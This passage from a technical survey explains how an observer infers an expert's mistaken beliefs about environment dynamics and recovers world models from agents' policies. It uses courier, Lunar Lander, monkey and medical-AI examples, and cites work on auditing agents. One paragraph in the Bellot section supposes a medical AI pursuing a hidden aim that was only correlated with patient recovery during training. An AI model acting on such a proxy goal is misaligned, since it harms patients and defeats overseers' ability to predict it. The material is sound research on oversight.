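Benac and colleagues also tried learning the reward alongside the dynamics. On the grid, the resulting policy earned 115.4, compared with 115.7 when they supplied the true reward. Their starting guess already had the correct reward of 10 at the goal, with zero everywhere else, so the method only had to find the penalties in the other states.

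## Inferring what the expert believes about the dynamics

An observer who assumes that the courier knows the true probability, p = 0.7, when the courier actually believes that p = 0.9, infers that a delivery is worth about 3.3 instead of 10. While p and the courier's belief stay the same, the observer still correctly predicts that the courier will take the icy road on 80% of icy mornings, because the errors in the inferred value and the assumed belief cancel out. Then the council publishes reliable figures, and both the observer and the courier learn that p has fallen to 0.5. The observer calculates an advantage of 3 − 0.5 × 3.3 = 1.3 for the icy road and predicts that the courier will take it on 72% of mornings. The courier, who values a delivery at 10, sees an advantage of 3 − 5 = −2 and takes it on only 20%.

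An observer who assumes that the expert's beliefs match the true probabilities is making an assumption economists call rational expectations. Rawat and Rust point out that a method can make this assumption without estimating any transition probabilities. "Model-free" methods calculate the expert's Q-values directly from the recorded next states, which treats those states as a fair sample of what the expert expected.

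### Why outcomes don't reveal beliefs

More data on what happened to the van would not have warned the observer. Ordinary regression needs labeled examples, and here the label would be the outcome the courier expected, which a camera can't record.

The courier's choices do depend on that expectation. If the observer knows β, the road costs and V, they can estimate the believed probability from the choices on 100 mornings with a standard error of about 0.04, slightly smaller than the 0.05 for the true probability. But this works only because the observer knows V. Beliefs are part of what Armstrong and Mindermann call the planner, and an observer can't separate the planner from the reward using the policy alone.

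### Fitting beliefs to tasks with known goals

Reddy and colleagues therefore first estimate the believed dynamics by watching a person perform training tasks with known rewards. They then use that estimate to work out what the person is trying to do in a new task. The method assumes that the person follows the softmax rule with soft Q-values and that their beliefs stay the same throughout the recording. It suits someone who has practised with a machine but still finds it unintuitive, but not a courier who revises the 0.9 after ending up in the ditch a few times.

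The estimation works as follows, with β = 1:

1. Set up a separate set of Q-values, Qᵢ, for each training task i, and a single model of the believed dynamics, T, for all the tasks.
2. Measure how badly the Q-values explain the recorded actions, using −Σ log πᵢ(a | s).
3. For every state and action, measure the gap between the Q-value and what the known reward and the believed dynamics imply: δᵢ(s, a) = Qᵢ(s, a) − Σ T(s′ | s, a)[Rᵢ(s, a, s′) + γVᵢ(s′)]
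4. Adjust the Q-values and T together to minimise −Σ log πᵢ(a | s) + (ρ/2) Σ δᵢ(s, a)²

Vᵢ is the soft value, so setting every δ to zero would enforce the soft Bellman equation exactly. Step 4 instead uses the standard penalty method, which penalises nonzero δ with adjustable strength ρ, so that ordinary optimisation software can solve the problem.

In the courier's case, Q-values of 2 for the icy road and 0 for the dry one fit the 80% as well as 8 and 6 do (with the courier's β). But the courier always gets through on the dry road, so its Q-value should be −4 + 10 = 6, and any other value incurs a penalty. The icy road's Q-value must then be 8 to fit the choices, and −1 + 10p equals 8 only if p = 0.9.

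When states are continuous, it is impossible to check δ at every state, so Reddy and colleagues check it on a sample of states and actions from random runs in the real environment. They also assume that the person expects one definite outcome from each action.

Demonstrations of a single training task aren't enough to determine what the expert believes about the dynamics. Suppose a player has to move a piece to a target on a grid and believes that the up key moves it left. When the target is on the left, the player presses up. The belief that the key moves the piece one square left explains this, but so does the belief that it sends the piece straight to the target. Similarly, the fitted dynamics can make every recorded action the best possible move for that one task. If the player also presses up from the same square when the target is somewhere else, the second explanation fails, because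 the key can't send the piece straight to both targets.

Reddy and colleagues also try restricting the beliefs by requiring that the result the player expects from each action be the real result of some available action. The player may then believe that the up key does what the left key really does, but not that it makes the piece jump across the board.

### Tests on simulated users

The grid tests simulated users who had scrambled ideas of what the four keys do. The grid had 49 squares, any of which could be the target. The estimated beliefs became more accurate with more training tasks. A scramble that was the same in every square was much easier to learn than one that varied from square to square. Restricting beliefs to real outcomes helped when the scramble was the same everywhere but had mixed effects when it varied.

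Another test drew on a classic psychology finding that people tend to ignore or underestimate inertia. The arrow keys accelerated a small mass, but the simulated user behaved as if the keys set its velocity directly and the mass would stop as soon as the push ended. The user kept overshooting the target and either oscillated around it or left the area. The method recovered both false beliefs from 1,000 demonstrations on each of 49 tasks.

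Reddy and colleagues also used the estimated beliefs to infer rewards from a misguided user on the grid. Maximum causal entropy produced inaccurate rewards under the assumption that the user knew the real dynamics, but accurate ones with the estimated beliefs. A variant of Herman and colleagues' estimator that inferred the reward and beliefs together did better than chance but much worse than first estimating the beliefs on known tasks. All these users followed the assumed choice rule, so the tests don't show how well the algorithm's model of behavior fits people.

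### The Lunar Lander study

Reddy and colleagues ran a test on people using *Lunar Lander*, a video game in which the player fires a main engine and two side thrusters to land a craft between two flags. The training tasks were nine possible landing sites. Twelve participants practised briefly and then played 45 rounds with computer assistance and 45 without, in an order that varied between participants.

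The game's physics depends on seven settings, such as engine power and game speed. The researchers could simulate the physics but had no formula for it, so they drew 100 random combinations of settings and represented a player's beliefs as a set of weights on these combinations. Game speed mattered far more than the other six settings. The players' actions made the most sense for a game slower than the real one, in which forces are weaker and the craft responds more gently. This matches how they played, since they often hit the ground as if they had underestimated gravity.

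Whenever a player pressed a key, the assistance program used this estimate to infer where the player expected the craft to go, then fired the thrusters that would come closest to that result in the real game. This did not require knowing the landing site. For players who started with assistance, the program used a model fitted to earlier participants.

| Measure | Without assistance | With assistance |
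|---|---|---|
| "I landed between the flags" | 1.92 | 4.00 |
| "I didn't crash" | 1.17 | 3.00 |
| "I intuitively understood the physics of the game" | 4.58 | 6.00 |
| "My intended actions were carried out" | 2.75 | 5.25 |
| "My actions were carried out" | 4.83 | 5.50 |
| Actions per minute | 18 | 84 |

The first five rows are average ratings from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). All the rating differences were statistically significant except for "My actions were carried out". The recorded landings are consistent with the ratings, as players succeeded significantly more often and crashed significantly less often with assistance. They also felt that the game followed their intentions better, even though the program was replacing their inputs.

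The study shows that the fitted model is useful, but not that the players held the beliefs it describes, which nobody has measured independently. The model contains no reaction delay, so a player who knew the true speed but always reacted a little late might look like someone who expected a slower game. Reddy and colleagues suggest that people may know the real dynamics and still plan with a simpler version to save effort. Models fitted to individual participants matched the pooled one, but a shared limit on human reactions could explain that as well as a shared belief could. The study compared the assistance only with no assistance, so a program that simply steadied the craft might have helped too.

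### Internal models in brain-machine interfaces

Neuroscientists can study beliefs under tighter control by connecting a brain directly to a computer. Golub, Yu and Chase (2015), in *Internal models for interpreting neural population activity during sensorimotor control*, recorded tens of neurons in the motor cortex of each of two rhesus monkeys. The monkeys moved a cursor to targets on a screen by changing the activity of these neurons. The experimenters chose the rule that turned activity into movement:

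x′ = Ax + Bu + b

Here x is the cursor's position and velocity, and u is the activity of the recorded neurons. The true dynamics are therefore known exactly, and the recording includes every signal that drives the cursor. The monkeys hit nearly all the targets, usually in less than a second, but the cursor sometimes took a roundabout path.

Golub and colleagues first checked that the monkeys predicted the cursor's movement. Visual information took 100 milliseconds to affect one monkey's neurons and 133 milliseconds for the other's. The monkeys' commands pointed most accurately at the target when measured from roughly the cursor's current position, which the monkeys could know only by predicting it. If they had steered from the last position they had seen, their commands would have been most accurate from that outdated position.

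The researchers then assumed that each monkey predicts the cursor with a rule of the same form but with its own A, B and b, and always aims straight at the target from where it thinks the cursor is. The second assumption stands in for a known reward. They fitted each monkey's rule to some trials and tested it on others. Commands that had sent the real cursor off course mostly pointed at the target under the fitted rule. The mismatch between the cursor's actual rule and the fitted one accounted for about 65% of the aiming errors, 70% in one monkey and 59% in the other.

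Golub and colleagues could not get this result from the cursor's movements alone. Rules fitted to the cursor's velocity left errors about as large as the real ones, or larger. The monkey's action is its neural activity, and the velocity also depends on the true dynamics. Suppose there are two neurons with activity u₁ and u₂, and the cursor's real velocity is u₁ + u₂, but the monkey's internal rule is 2u₁. If both neurons have an activity of 3, both rules give a velocity of 6. If u₁ is 3 and u₂ is 1, the real velocity is 4, though the monkey expected 6. An observer who sees only the 4 can't tell which velocity the monkey wanted.

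The 65% is not conclusive by itself, because the fitting procedure uses any pattern in the neurons that predicts the target's direction, whether or not the monkey expected that pattern to move the cursor. Two further results support interpreting the fitted rule as the monkey's belief. First, the procedure assumed nothing about speed, yet the fitted rule implied that the monkeys meant the cursor to stay steadier before each movement, and then move faster, than it actually did. Second, in 36 experiments with one monkey, the researchers changed how some neurons drove the cursor. The rule fitted to the most recent 48 trials gradually shifted towards the new mapping, and shifted back when the researchers restored the old one. Some mismatch remained even after the monkey had adapted.

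### When the expert can't see the state

An animal can be wrong about both where it is and what its actions do. It estimates its current state from noisy senses and uses its model of the dynamics to update that estimate as it moves. Kwon, Schrater and colleagues (2020) infer such an agent's reward and believed dynamics together in *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics*. They assume the agent is rational but possibly misinformed, so it chooses the best action under its own reward and its own model of the world.

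The observer can see the true state and the agent's actions, but not what the agent sensed. The method works around this:

1. Train one neural network to act well for every agent in a family. Its inputs are the agent's estimate of the state and a list of parameters, θ, that describe the agent's reward, believed dynamics and sensory noise.
2. Guess θ for the agent under study.
3. Generate 50 series of observations that this agent might have had, and work out the estimates of the state that each series would have produced.
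4. Adjust θ to make the recorded actions and the generated observations more probable, and go back to step 3.

Step 1 takes a lot of computation, but the observer then doesn't have to solve a new planning problem for every guess.

Kwon and colleagues tested the method on a virtual-reality task that neuroscientists already use with monkeys. A "firefly" blinks briefly on the ground, and the agent earns a reward for steering towards it and stopping close enough. The ground has no lasting landmarks, so the agent has to judge its position from the visual flow as it moves. The researchers simulated the agents so that they could check the inferred parameters against the true ones, and they left real animals to later work. From 500 fireflies, the method recovered parameters close to the true values. They had no other method to compare it with, since none handled continuous states and actions.

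Varying the distance to the firefly helps separate what an agent wants from what it believes. If the firefly is 4 metres away, a monkey that overestimates its own speed by a quarter stops after 3.2 metres. So does a monkey that judges its speed correctly but is content to stop 0.8 metres short. If the firefly is 8 metres away, the first monkey stops after 6.4 metres and the second after 7.2.

Neural recordings fit the idea that animals act on internal estimates. *Population coding of strategic variables during foraging in freely moving macaques* reports prefrontal cortex recordings from monkeys that chose freely when and where to look for rewards. The monkeys' choices reflected an understanding that waiting longer improves the chance of a reward. A compressed summary of the neural activity predicted their next choices better than the true task variables did. This supports the general premise,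 but not any particular estimate of an animal's believed dynamics.

### Inverse planning

Cognitive scientists study how people work out each other's goals and beliefs. One influential account, inverse planning, holds that observers imagine how someone with given aims and beliefs would act, and then reason backwards from the actions. *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (2025) writes this out as Bayesian inference. For a single decision, it reduces to

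P(goal, belief | action) ∝ P(goal) × P(belief) × P(action | goal, belief)

The last factor is a softmax over the cost of the best plan under the person's beliefs. The full model also covers many steps and describes how the person updates their beliefs after each observation.

Suppose a colleague walks past the nearby kitchen to a distant one. Both kitchens normally have coffee, but only the distant one has tea. You think there is an 80% chance that your colleague wants coffee, and a 10% chance that your colleague believes the nearby coffee machine is broken. Someone who wants coffee and thinks the machine works would walk past the nearby kitchen 5% of the time. Someone with any of the other three combinations of desire and belief would do so 95% of the time.

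| Goal | Believed state of the nearby machine | Before the walk | After the walk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee | Working | 72% | 12% |
| Coffee | Broken | 8% | 25% |
| Tea | Working | 18% | 57% |
| Tea | Broken | 2% | 6% |

The walk makes tea the more likely goal and triples the probability that your colleague thinks the machine is broken. If your colleague had first passed a sign saying the machine was broken, you might already think it 95% likely that they believed it. The probability that they want coffee would then be 79% after the walk, almost the same as before it. Knowing what someone has seen can therefore help you separate their goals from their beliefs, even when those beliefs are false.

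Rawat and Rust trace this approach to work by Chris Baker and colleagues, who in 2017 modelled people as planners acting on beliefs that may be wrong. In one experiment, participants watched animations of a student looking for lunch among food trucks, some out of sight, and judged which food the student preferred and what the student had expected to find. The model's inferences closely matched the participants' judgements. The match is evidence about how people interpret behaviour, but it doesn't show that their interpretations are right, because an animated student has no beliefs to check them against.

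### Estimating the reward and the beliefs together

Often the observer has only one kind of task and doesn't know the reward. In *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ran Wei and colleagues deal with this case by assuming in advance that the expert's model is fairly accurate. They look for the reward and believed dynamics, P̂, that maximise the average over recorded steps of

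log π(a | s) + λ log P̂(s′ | s, a)

The first term depends on both the reward and the beliefs. The second is larger when the recorded outcomes are likely under those beliefs, and λ sets how accurate the observer assumes the expert's model is. Setting λ = 1 gives the sum that Herman and colleagues maximise.

Suppose the observer knows that V = 10 and has a record of 100 mornings, 80 of them icy, with 56 arrivals on the ice. The courier's choices imply a belief of 0.9, while the outcomes give 0.7. The estimate is 0.88 at λ = 0.1, 0.82 at λ = 1 and 0.74 at λ = 10. If the observer doesn't know V, any λ above zero gives p = 0.7 and V = 3.3, as Herman and colleagues' method would. The prior then resolves the ambiguity in favor of a correct belief, so the estimate is wrong if the courier is mistaken.

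Wei and colleagues mainly want a policy that performs well, and for that purpose the prior has a useful side effect. With β = 1, the log-probability of each recorded action is Q(s, a) − V(s), and Q is the reward plus γ times the expected value of the next state. If the believed dynamics are accurate on the recorded steps, then over a whole run the value of each next state cancels on average against the V subtracted one step later. With later steps discounted, this leaves

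log-likelihood = the expert's total reward in the real environment − V(s₀)

V(s₀) is the soft value of the best policy from the starting state in the estimated model, so the fit can improve by lowering this value. A large λ prevents the fit from changing the dynamics where there are data, so it changes them elsewhere and makes untried actions lead to bad outcomes. A policy trained in this model learns to stay close to situations covered by the data. Other methods that learn from fixed recordings produce the same caution by adding a hand-designed penalty for unfamiliar situations.

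Suppose a lane through the woods also carries no penalty, and the courier never takes it in 100 mornings. If the courier thought the lane had a 50% chance of leading to the door, the lane's Q-value would be 5 and the courier would use it on 9% of mornings. The chance of never seeing it used would then be about 1 in 14,000, compared with 73% if the courier thought the lane was impassable. The lane is therefore a dead end in the fitted model, and a learner that plans with this model avoids it. That helps the learner if the lane floods, but if the courier has simply never heard of the lane, the learner may miss a good route.

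Wei and colleagues also bound how much the learner's performance can differ from the expert's. Apart from other constants, the bound multiplies the error in the policy by 1/(1 − γ) and the square root of the error in the dynamics by 1/(1 − γ)². With γ = 0.99, these factors are 100 and 10,000, which is why the researchers advise against letting the beliefs differ greatly from the recorded outcomes.

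The first experiment used a five-by-five grid with a goal in one corner and 100 recorded runs. With λ = 0.5 or 10, the method placed high rewards only near the goal. With λ = 0.001, it spread them over squares much further away, and the estimated dynamics allowed impossible diagonal moves, mostly towards the goal. These estimates wrongly attributed part of the expert's success to favourable dynamics. Estimating the dynamics first and the reward afterwards also produced impossible moves, but in random directions.

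They then trained three simulated robots, using ten expert runs for each and a larger set of recorded transitions of varying quality. Across nine combinations of robot and data, their methods had the best average score in six, came very close to the best in two, and did clearly worse in one. In that last case, the data covered little of the expert's behaviour, and the researchers suggest that the method became too cautious. The version that follows the full objective usually scored higher than a simplified one but was less stable in training.

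These results support the method as a way to learn robust policies. They provide little evidence about whether it can recover an expert's false beliefs, because the tests reward accurate dynamics. Wei and colleagues leave priors suited to biased human demonstrators for future work.

### What separates beliefs from goals

A known goal is the simplest extra evidence. The study of professional tennis servers could assume that players want to win the game, and Rawat and Rust report that it attributes their poor choices to distorted beliefs. In a laboratory, an experimenter can set the goal by paying participants to achieve it, though they may also care about finishing early or looking clever.

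If the observer doesn't know the goal, a known change to it can be enough. Suppose the courier's employer adds a bonus of 20 to each delivery, and the share of icy mornings falls from 80% to 50%. With β and the road costs known, the two shares give

(1 − p)V = 1

(1 − p)(V + 20) = 3

so the courier believes that p = 0.9 and values an ordinary delivery at 10. With 100 mornings before the bonus and 100 after it, the standard error of p is about 0.02. A bonus of only 5 would lower the share to 74%, and the standard error would be about 0.1, as large as the risk that the observer is trying to measure.

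The observer can also change the courier's beliefs instead of the goal. Once a published figure tells everyone that p is 0.5, the observer can infer V = 10 from the courier's 20% rate on icy mornings, then use that value and the earlier 80% rate to infer that the courier previously believed p was 0.9. This works only if the courier trusts the published figure.

Asking the expert is easier than inferring their beliefs from behaviour, but small errors in the answer matter. If the courier says that p is 0.95 but acts as if it is 0.9, the observer will infer that a delivery is worth 20 instead of 10, because V = 1/(1 − p). People find it hard to distinguish a 5% risk from a 10% one, so a stated belief is most useful as a check on an estimate from behaviour.

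*Math for AI safety* (2026) presents a theorem about what can be inferred from the choices of an agent with a known utility across many altered versions of an environment. Each version changes one variable or hides some of the agent's observations, and the agent knows which version it is in. If the agent chooses optimally in all of them, its choices reveal the exact causal structure and probabilities of everything that affects its utility, except in some exceptional environments. If it falls slightly short, its choices reveal these approximately. But an agent that does this well in every version can't be badly wrong about how they work, so the theorem recovers the true dynamics and doesn't cover an expert who is mistaken about them.

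## Recovering a model of the environment from a policy alone

A policy specifies an agent's choices but not their consequences. Knowing that the courier takes the icy road on 80% of mornings doesn't tell us how often the van reaches the door or slides into the ditch. Earlier, we could infer a probability from that habit only because we knew the value of a delivery, the cost of each road and β, and even then we got the probability the courier believed, not the true one. Richens and colleagues prove that some policies reveal the true dynamics without any of those numbers or any recorded transitions. The policy must belong to an agent that will pursue any goal we set and is reasonably good at all of them.

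### Goals, depth and failure rate

Suppose a delivery robot replaces the courier. Its goals have no numerical rewards, and it either achieves a goal or fails. The simplest goals require a state or action to occur now, at the next step or eventually. We can put these goals in a sequence, and join several sequences with "or". The depth of a goal, n, is the number of parts in its longest sequence, so "reach the door eventually, then return to the depot eventually" has a depth of 2.

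The agent's failure rate, δ, measures how far it falls short of the best possible agent. For every goal of depth n or less, its chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the highest chance any policy could achieve. If the best policy succeeds 60% of the time, an agent with δ = 0.1 must succeed at least 54% of the time.

The theorem also requires a finite number of states, transition probabilities that never change, and a way to get from every state to every other (so someone has to tow the van out of the ditch). The agent must see the full state and never randomise. Its policy then determines an estimate of every transition probability P, with an error of at most

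√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

With P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the bound is about 0.105 at n = 51 and 0.033 at n = 501. Long goals can make up for poor performance. With δ = 0.9, an agent may succeed only a tenth as often as the best possible agent, but the bound is still 0.1 at n = 501.

### Finding the switching point

To measure the chance p that the icy road is passable, we offer the robot a choice between two bets on the road:

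- sound the horn, then try the icy road ten times and get through at most k times; or
- flash the lights, then try the icy road ten times and get through more than k times.

The robot can't influence how often it gets through. It can only pick the likelier bet, and its first action shows which one it picked. We ask the question again for different values of k and note where the answer changes. With p = 0.7, the chances are:

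| k | At most k successes | More than k successes | Best first action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 85% | Lights |
| 6 | 35% | 65% | Lights |
| 7 | 62% | 38% | Horn |
| 8 | 85% | 15% | Horn |

A flawless robot switches at k = 7, which gives p = 7/10 = 0.7. We only need to know which action it would take first, so it doesn't have to drive anywhere. Repeating the procedure for every combination of state, action and next state recovers the whole transition function.

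An imperfect robot may pick the worse bet if the two are close enough. With δ = 0.1 it still has to switch at 7, since 38% is much less than nine-tenths of 62%. With δ = 0.5 it could switch anywhere from 6 to 8.

The error bound follows from this slack. Let X be the number of successes in N attempts and k* the switching point. The agent's choices on either side of k* imply that X ≤ k* and X ≥ k* each have probability at least (1 − δ)/(2 − δ). The one-sided version of Chebyshev's inequality limits the probability that X is t or more standard deviations above its average to 1/(1 + t²), and likewise below. If k* is t standard deviations from the average, these bounds together give t² ≤ 1/(1 − δ), so k* is within √(Np(1 − p)/(1 − δ)) of the average, Np. Dividing by N gives the error in p. Each attempt adds two parts to the goal (set out, then see what happens) and the signal adds one, so n =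 2N + 1. The bounds at n = 51 and n = 501 correspond to 25 and 250 attempts.

The bets are simple to describe but complicated to write as formal goals, because they combine every possible order of successes and failures, 1,024 of them for ten attempts. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) shows that goals combining only two sequences are enough. We can ask the robot to choose between ten successes in a row and r failures in a row. At p = 0.7, ten successes have a 2.8% chance, two failures 9% and three failures 2.7%. A flawless robot therefore prefers two failures to ten successes, but ten successes to three failures, which shows that p is between 0.70 and 0.75. With these goals, the error shrinks roughly as (log n)/n, faster than the 1/√n of the original bound.

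### What the policy leaves out

The procedure can miss rare events. Suppose the icy road has a 1 in 1,000 chance of collapsing on each trip. There is a 78% chance that it never collapses in 250 trips, so a flawless robot bets on zero collapses and we estimate the probability of collapse as zero. An agent can therefore be excellent at goals of this depth without knowing about such a risk.

Agents that can handle only one-step goals reveal nothing about the environment's transition probabilities. Richens and colleagues consider an agent that is perfect whenever the goal concerns the very next state and may fail at anything longer. If the probability of reaching a given next state were the same for every action, any choice would be optimal, whether that probability were 0, 1 or something in between. The agent's choices therefore can't exclude any value. The courier's choice between two roads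 was informative because the risk could be compared with known costs. Goals that only succeed or fail provide no such costs, so the comparison has to come from repeated attempts.

Cifuentes extends the theorem to agents that randomise, provided δ is below 0.5. This limit is needed because an agent that tosses a coin to choose between the two bets always achieves at least half of the best success rate, yet its choices contain no information about p.

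Cifuentes also extends the result to agents that can't see the full state. Oddly, the proof covers even a blind agent, which can eventually reach any place by wandering at random. Such an agent must still know the odds to choose the better bet, though it will never find out whether it won. The proof depends on stating the goals in terms of the true states and setting no deadline. If the goals refer only to what the agent observes, a blind agent can be optimal without knowing anything about the underlying environment.

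The theorem concerns what information the policy contains, and Richens and colleagues explicitly make no claim about how the agent uses it. A lookup table with the correct first action for every goal would satisfy every condition of the theorem, and we could extract p = 0.7 from it, although the table does no planning and has no entry for p. This distinction matters because people use "world model" loosely. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, lists uses of the term ranging from predictors of an action's effects to video generators, and notes that one can view even a policy as implicitly containing a world model.

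### Tests on simulated agents

Richens and colleagues tested the extraction in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action could lead to at most five next states. They trained agents on 500 to 10,000 steps of random behaviour, with ten agents for each length. They queried each agent with the simpler kind of goal and compared the recovered probabilities with the true ones. The table shows the average error.

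| Training steps | Maximum depth 10 | Maximum depth 50 | Maximum depth 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.077 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.031 |

Every agent failed completely on some goals, so δ was 1 and the theorem gave no guarantee. The recovered models were still fairly accurate, which suggests that good average performance can be enough in practice.

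Beyond a depth of about 50, longer goals hardly reduced the error, but more training did. The remaining error is probably in the agents' own models. With 10,000 steps, an agent tries each action in each state about 100 times on average, and estimating a probability of 0.2 from 100 tries gives a typical error of 0.03, close to the 0.031 in the table. The agents planned with an explicit model estimated from their training steps, and the extraction procedure recovered that model without looking inside them. The experiment therefore shows that the procedure works on agents known to have a model, but it doesn't test whether agents trained without one acquire it.

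### Competent agents and mistaken ones

If the robot wrongly believes that p = 0.9, it will switch at k = 9 and we will estimate 0.9. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because such a robot isn't competent. At k = 8 it bets on more than eight successes, which has a 15% chance, when the other bet has an 85% chance. Its failure rate is at least 0.82, which makes the error bound too loose to be useful. Richens and colleagues point out that if we assume only that the agent acts competently according to its own beliefs, the same procedure returns the agent's subjective model instead of the true one.

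We can't tell from the answers alone which of the two we have recovered. A competent robot on a road with p = 0.9 and a mistaken robot on a road with p = 0.7 give identical answers. In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove more generally that when an agent performs badly on a set of goals, one can construct a false model of the environment in which the same behaviour looks competent.

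They also argue that no realistic agent is competent at goals of every depth. An imperfect agent that acts only on the current state and goal will fall below any fixed standard of performance once the goals are deep enough, because small shortfalls build up over successive subtasks, as a clone's errors can over a long run. This limits how far very long goals can compensate for a high failure rate.

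Lu and colleagues therefore check the agent one transition at a time:

1. Choose a transition, such as getting through on the icy road.
2. Offer the agent a choice between exactly r successes in N attempts and exactly r + 1, for each r from 0 to N − 1.
3. Convert each answer into a limit on p. For a flawless agent, preferring r + 1 means that p is at least (r + 1)/(N + 1).
4. Compare the resulting range with the true probability, or a good estimate of it, and certify the transition if the range contains it.

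With p = 0.7 and ten attempts, a flawless robot prefers seven successes to six or eight. This preference implies that p is between 7/11 and 8/11, or about 0.64 and 0.73.

For certified transitions and failure rates below 0.5, the error is at most

1 / (2(N + 1)(1 − 2δ)) + δP(1 − P) / (1 − 2δ)

With P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the new bound is 0.055 for 25 attempts, about half the original theorem's bound of 0.105. At 250 attempts the two bounds are nearly equal, and beyond that the original is tighter, because the new bound's second term doesn't shrink with more attempts. The new bound is therefore most useful for short goals and very competent agents.

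Because step 4 requires already knowing the environment's probability from a simulator, recorded data or system identification, the procedure is an audit of the agent. Lu and colleagues tested it on ten agents in another environment with 20 states and 5 actions. With 100 attempts, 29.2% of the transitions passed at δ = 0.1 and 7.3% at δ = 0.01. Certified transitions had much smaller errors than the rest, but partly because the filter rejects transitions where the agent's answers contradict the truth.

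A maze with 625 positions gave more practical evidence. The agent reliably fetched a key and opened a door when the researchers placed them at certified transitions, but it often got stuck in loops when they placed a pen and paper at uncertified ones. A failed certificate doesn't show whether the agent's plan or its model was bad, since either can produce the same mistake.

### One task instead of thousands

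All of this requires being able to question the agent. The environment in the first experiment has 20 × 5 × 20 = 2,000 transition probabilities. With goals of 250 attempts, a binary search needs eight questions per probability, or 16,000 in total. A computer program can answer that many, but a human expert can't, and an archive of recordings can't be questioned at all.

Demonstrations usually show a single task, which is like seeing the robot choose at only one value of k. If it bet on more than five successes at k = 5, we would learn that p is at least about 0.55, assuming it never errs. Watching it make the same choice a thousand times would add nothing. Reddy and colleagues had the same problem when inferring mistaken beliefs, and they also needed several tasks with known goals.

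Recordings include the outcomes of the driver's actions, which a policy alone does not, so we can count how often each action leads to each outcome without assuming that the driver is competent. Extracting a model from a policy is more attractive when we can query the agent but have little data on its environment. Richens and colleagues have in mind AI systems that come to understand their environment better than their supervisors do.

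### Predicting the agent somewhere new

Even a perfect transition function doesn't always determine what the agent will do when its surroundings change. Richens and colleagues describe two quantities that change together within a single step. The transition probabilities are the same whichever quantity causes the other, and an agent can achieve every goal without knowing which does. The difference matters if someone interferes with one of them. In an example from *Math for AI safety*, a thermostat keeps a room at its set temperature only while the mechanisms around it stay the same.

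In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) ask how much an observer can predict in such cases. They generously assume that the observer knows the agent's objective and has unlimited data on the outcomes of every decision in the original environment. They also assume that the agent has an internal causal model that predicts those outcomes correctly, and that it always picks the best decision according to its model.

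In their example, a medical AI chooses between treatments A and B. Blood pressure, which is either on or off target, also affects recovery. In the original environment, 40% of patients are on target, and the AI prefers B because more patients recover with it. The hospital then starts treating patients who also take a second drug, which always puts blood pressure on target. Two internal models can fit the original data exactly but make different predictions for these patients.

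| Situation | Recover with A | Recover with B |
|---|---|---|
| Original patients, either model | 40% | 60% |
| With the second drug, first model | 20% | 80% |
| With the second drug, second model | 80% | 40% |

The models agree about the patients who were on target anyway but differ about the other 60% once the drug has changed their blood pressure. In the first model, none of these patients recover with A and two-thirds recover with B. In the second, all of them recover with A and none with B. The original data only show how these patients fare with their blood pressure off target, so more data of the same kind can't show which model is right. We don't know which model the AI has, so we can't predict which treatment it will choose.

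An observer can rule out a decision only if it does worse than some alternative in every model that fits the data. To check whether the AI might still choose A, we take the best case for A, in which every off-target patient recovers with A and none does with B. Of all the original patients, 40% were on target and recovered with B, while 20% were on target and recovered with A. B's 20-point lead is smaller than the 60% of patients who were off target, about whom we know nothing, so A could still be ahead by 40 points. In the best case for B, B is ahead by 80 points.

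The prediction therefore depends on how common the new condition already was. Among patients on target, everyone recovered with B and half recovered with A. If more than two-thirds of the original patients had been on target, B would have had the higher overall recovery rate whatever happened to the other patients, and we could have ruled out A.

Observing the agent in several environments can narrow the range, for instance if earlier experiments fixed some of the quantities that the new situation will change. Bellot and colleagues prove that if the AI learns that the causes of blood pressure have changed but not how, the observer can't rule out any decision, whatever the original data look like. Even in the original environment, behaviour can't establish some of the AI's beliefs, such as whether it considers its decisions fair, in the sense that a person would have done equally well as a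 member of another group.

Bellot and colleagues then relax their assumptions one at a time. If the AI's predictions may be slightly wrong even in the original environment (by up to 0.1 on a standard measure of distance between probabilities), A could come out ahead by 55 points instead of 40. The AI might also be pursuing an aim other than recovery that was correlated with recovery during training. If at least 90% of patients who recover also satisfy this other aim, A could be ahead by up to 64 points. If the observer knows nothing about how the two aims are related, they can't use the AI's behaviour to rule out anything it might do next.

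## Copying, reward inference and explicit dynamics models compared

Which method to use depends largely on what will change after the recording ends.

| Method | What it needs | What it assumes about the expert | What it produces | If the dynamics change | If the goal changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | Recorded states and actions | Acts on what the learner can see and is worth copying | A policy | The policy stays the same | The policy stays the same |
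| Outcome matching | Demonstrations, plus practice in the environment or a model of it | Achieves results worth equalling | A policy | The learner must practise again, and the old results may be out of reach | The old results are the wrong target |
| Inverse reinforcement learning | Demonstrations and transition probabilities | Follows a stated choice rule and usually knows the true dynamics | A reward | The reward carries over | The learner needs new demonstrations |
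| System identification | Varied actions and their consequences | Nothing about goals or skill | A model of the true dynamics | The learner needs new data on whatever changed | The model carries over |
| Belief inference | Demonstrations of tasks with known goals | Follows a stated choice rule and keeps the same beliefs | A model of the believed dynamics | The beliefs carry over until the expert notices | The beliefs carry over |
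| World-model recovery | Answers to questions about many goals | Is competent at all of them | A model of the true dynamics | The observer must question an agent that has adapted | The model carries over |

Errors also carry over to new conditions. A reward inferred under a wrong assumption about how the expert chooses actions will mislead a planner, and so will a dynamics model fitted to demonstrations in which the state always determined the action.

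Suppose everyone learns that the probability of the courier's icy road being passable has fallen from 0.9 to 0.5. A clone still takes it on 80% of mornings, whereas a model with the correct reward and the new probability predicts that the courier will take it on 20%. Taking the icy road is now worth 4 and taking the dry road 6, so the clone earns 4.4 a morning and the courier 5.6. A planner with the same reward but without the courier's lapses always takes the dry road and earns 6. An apprentice that tries to match the courier's old rates of 92% for deliveries and 80% for taking the icy road can no longer match both. It comes closest by taking the icy road on 67% of mornings, which earns 4.7.

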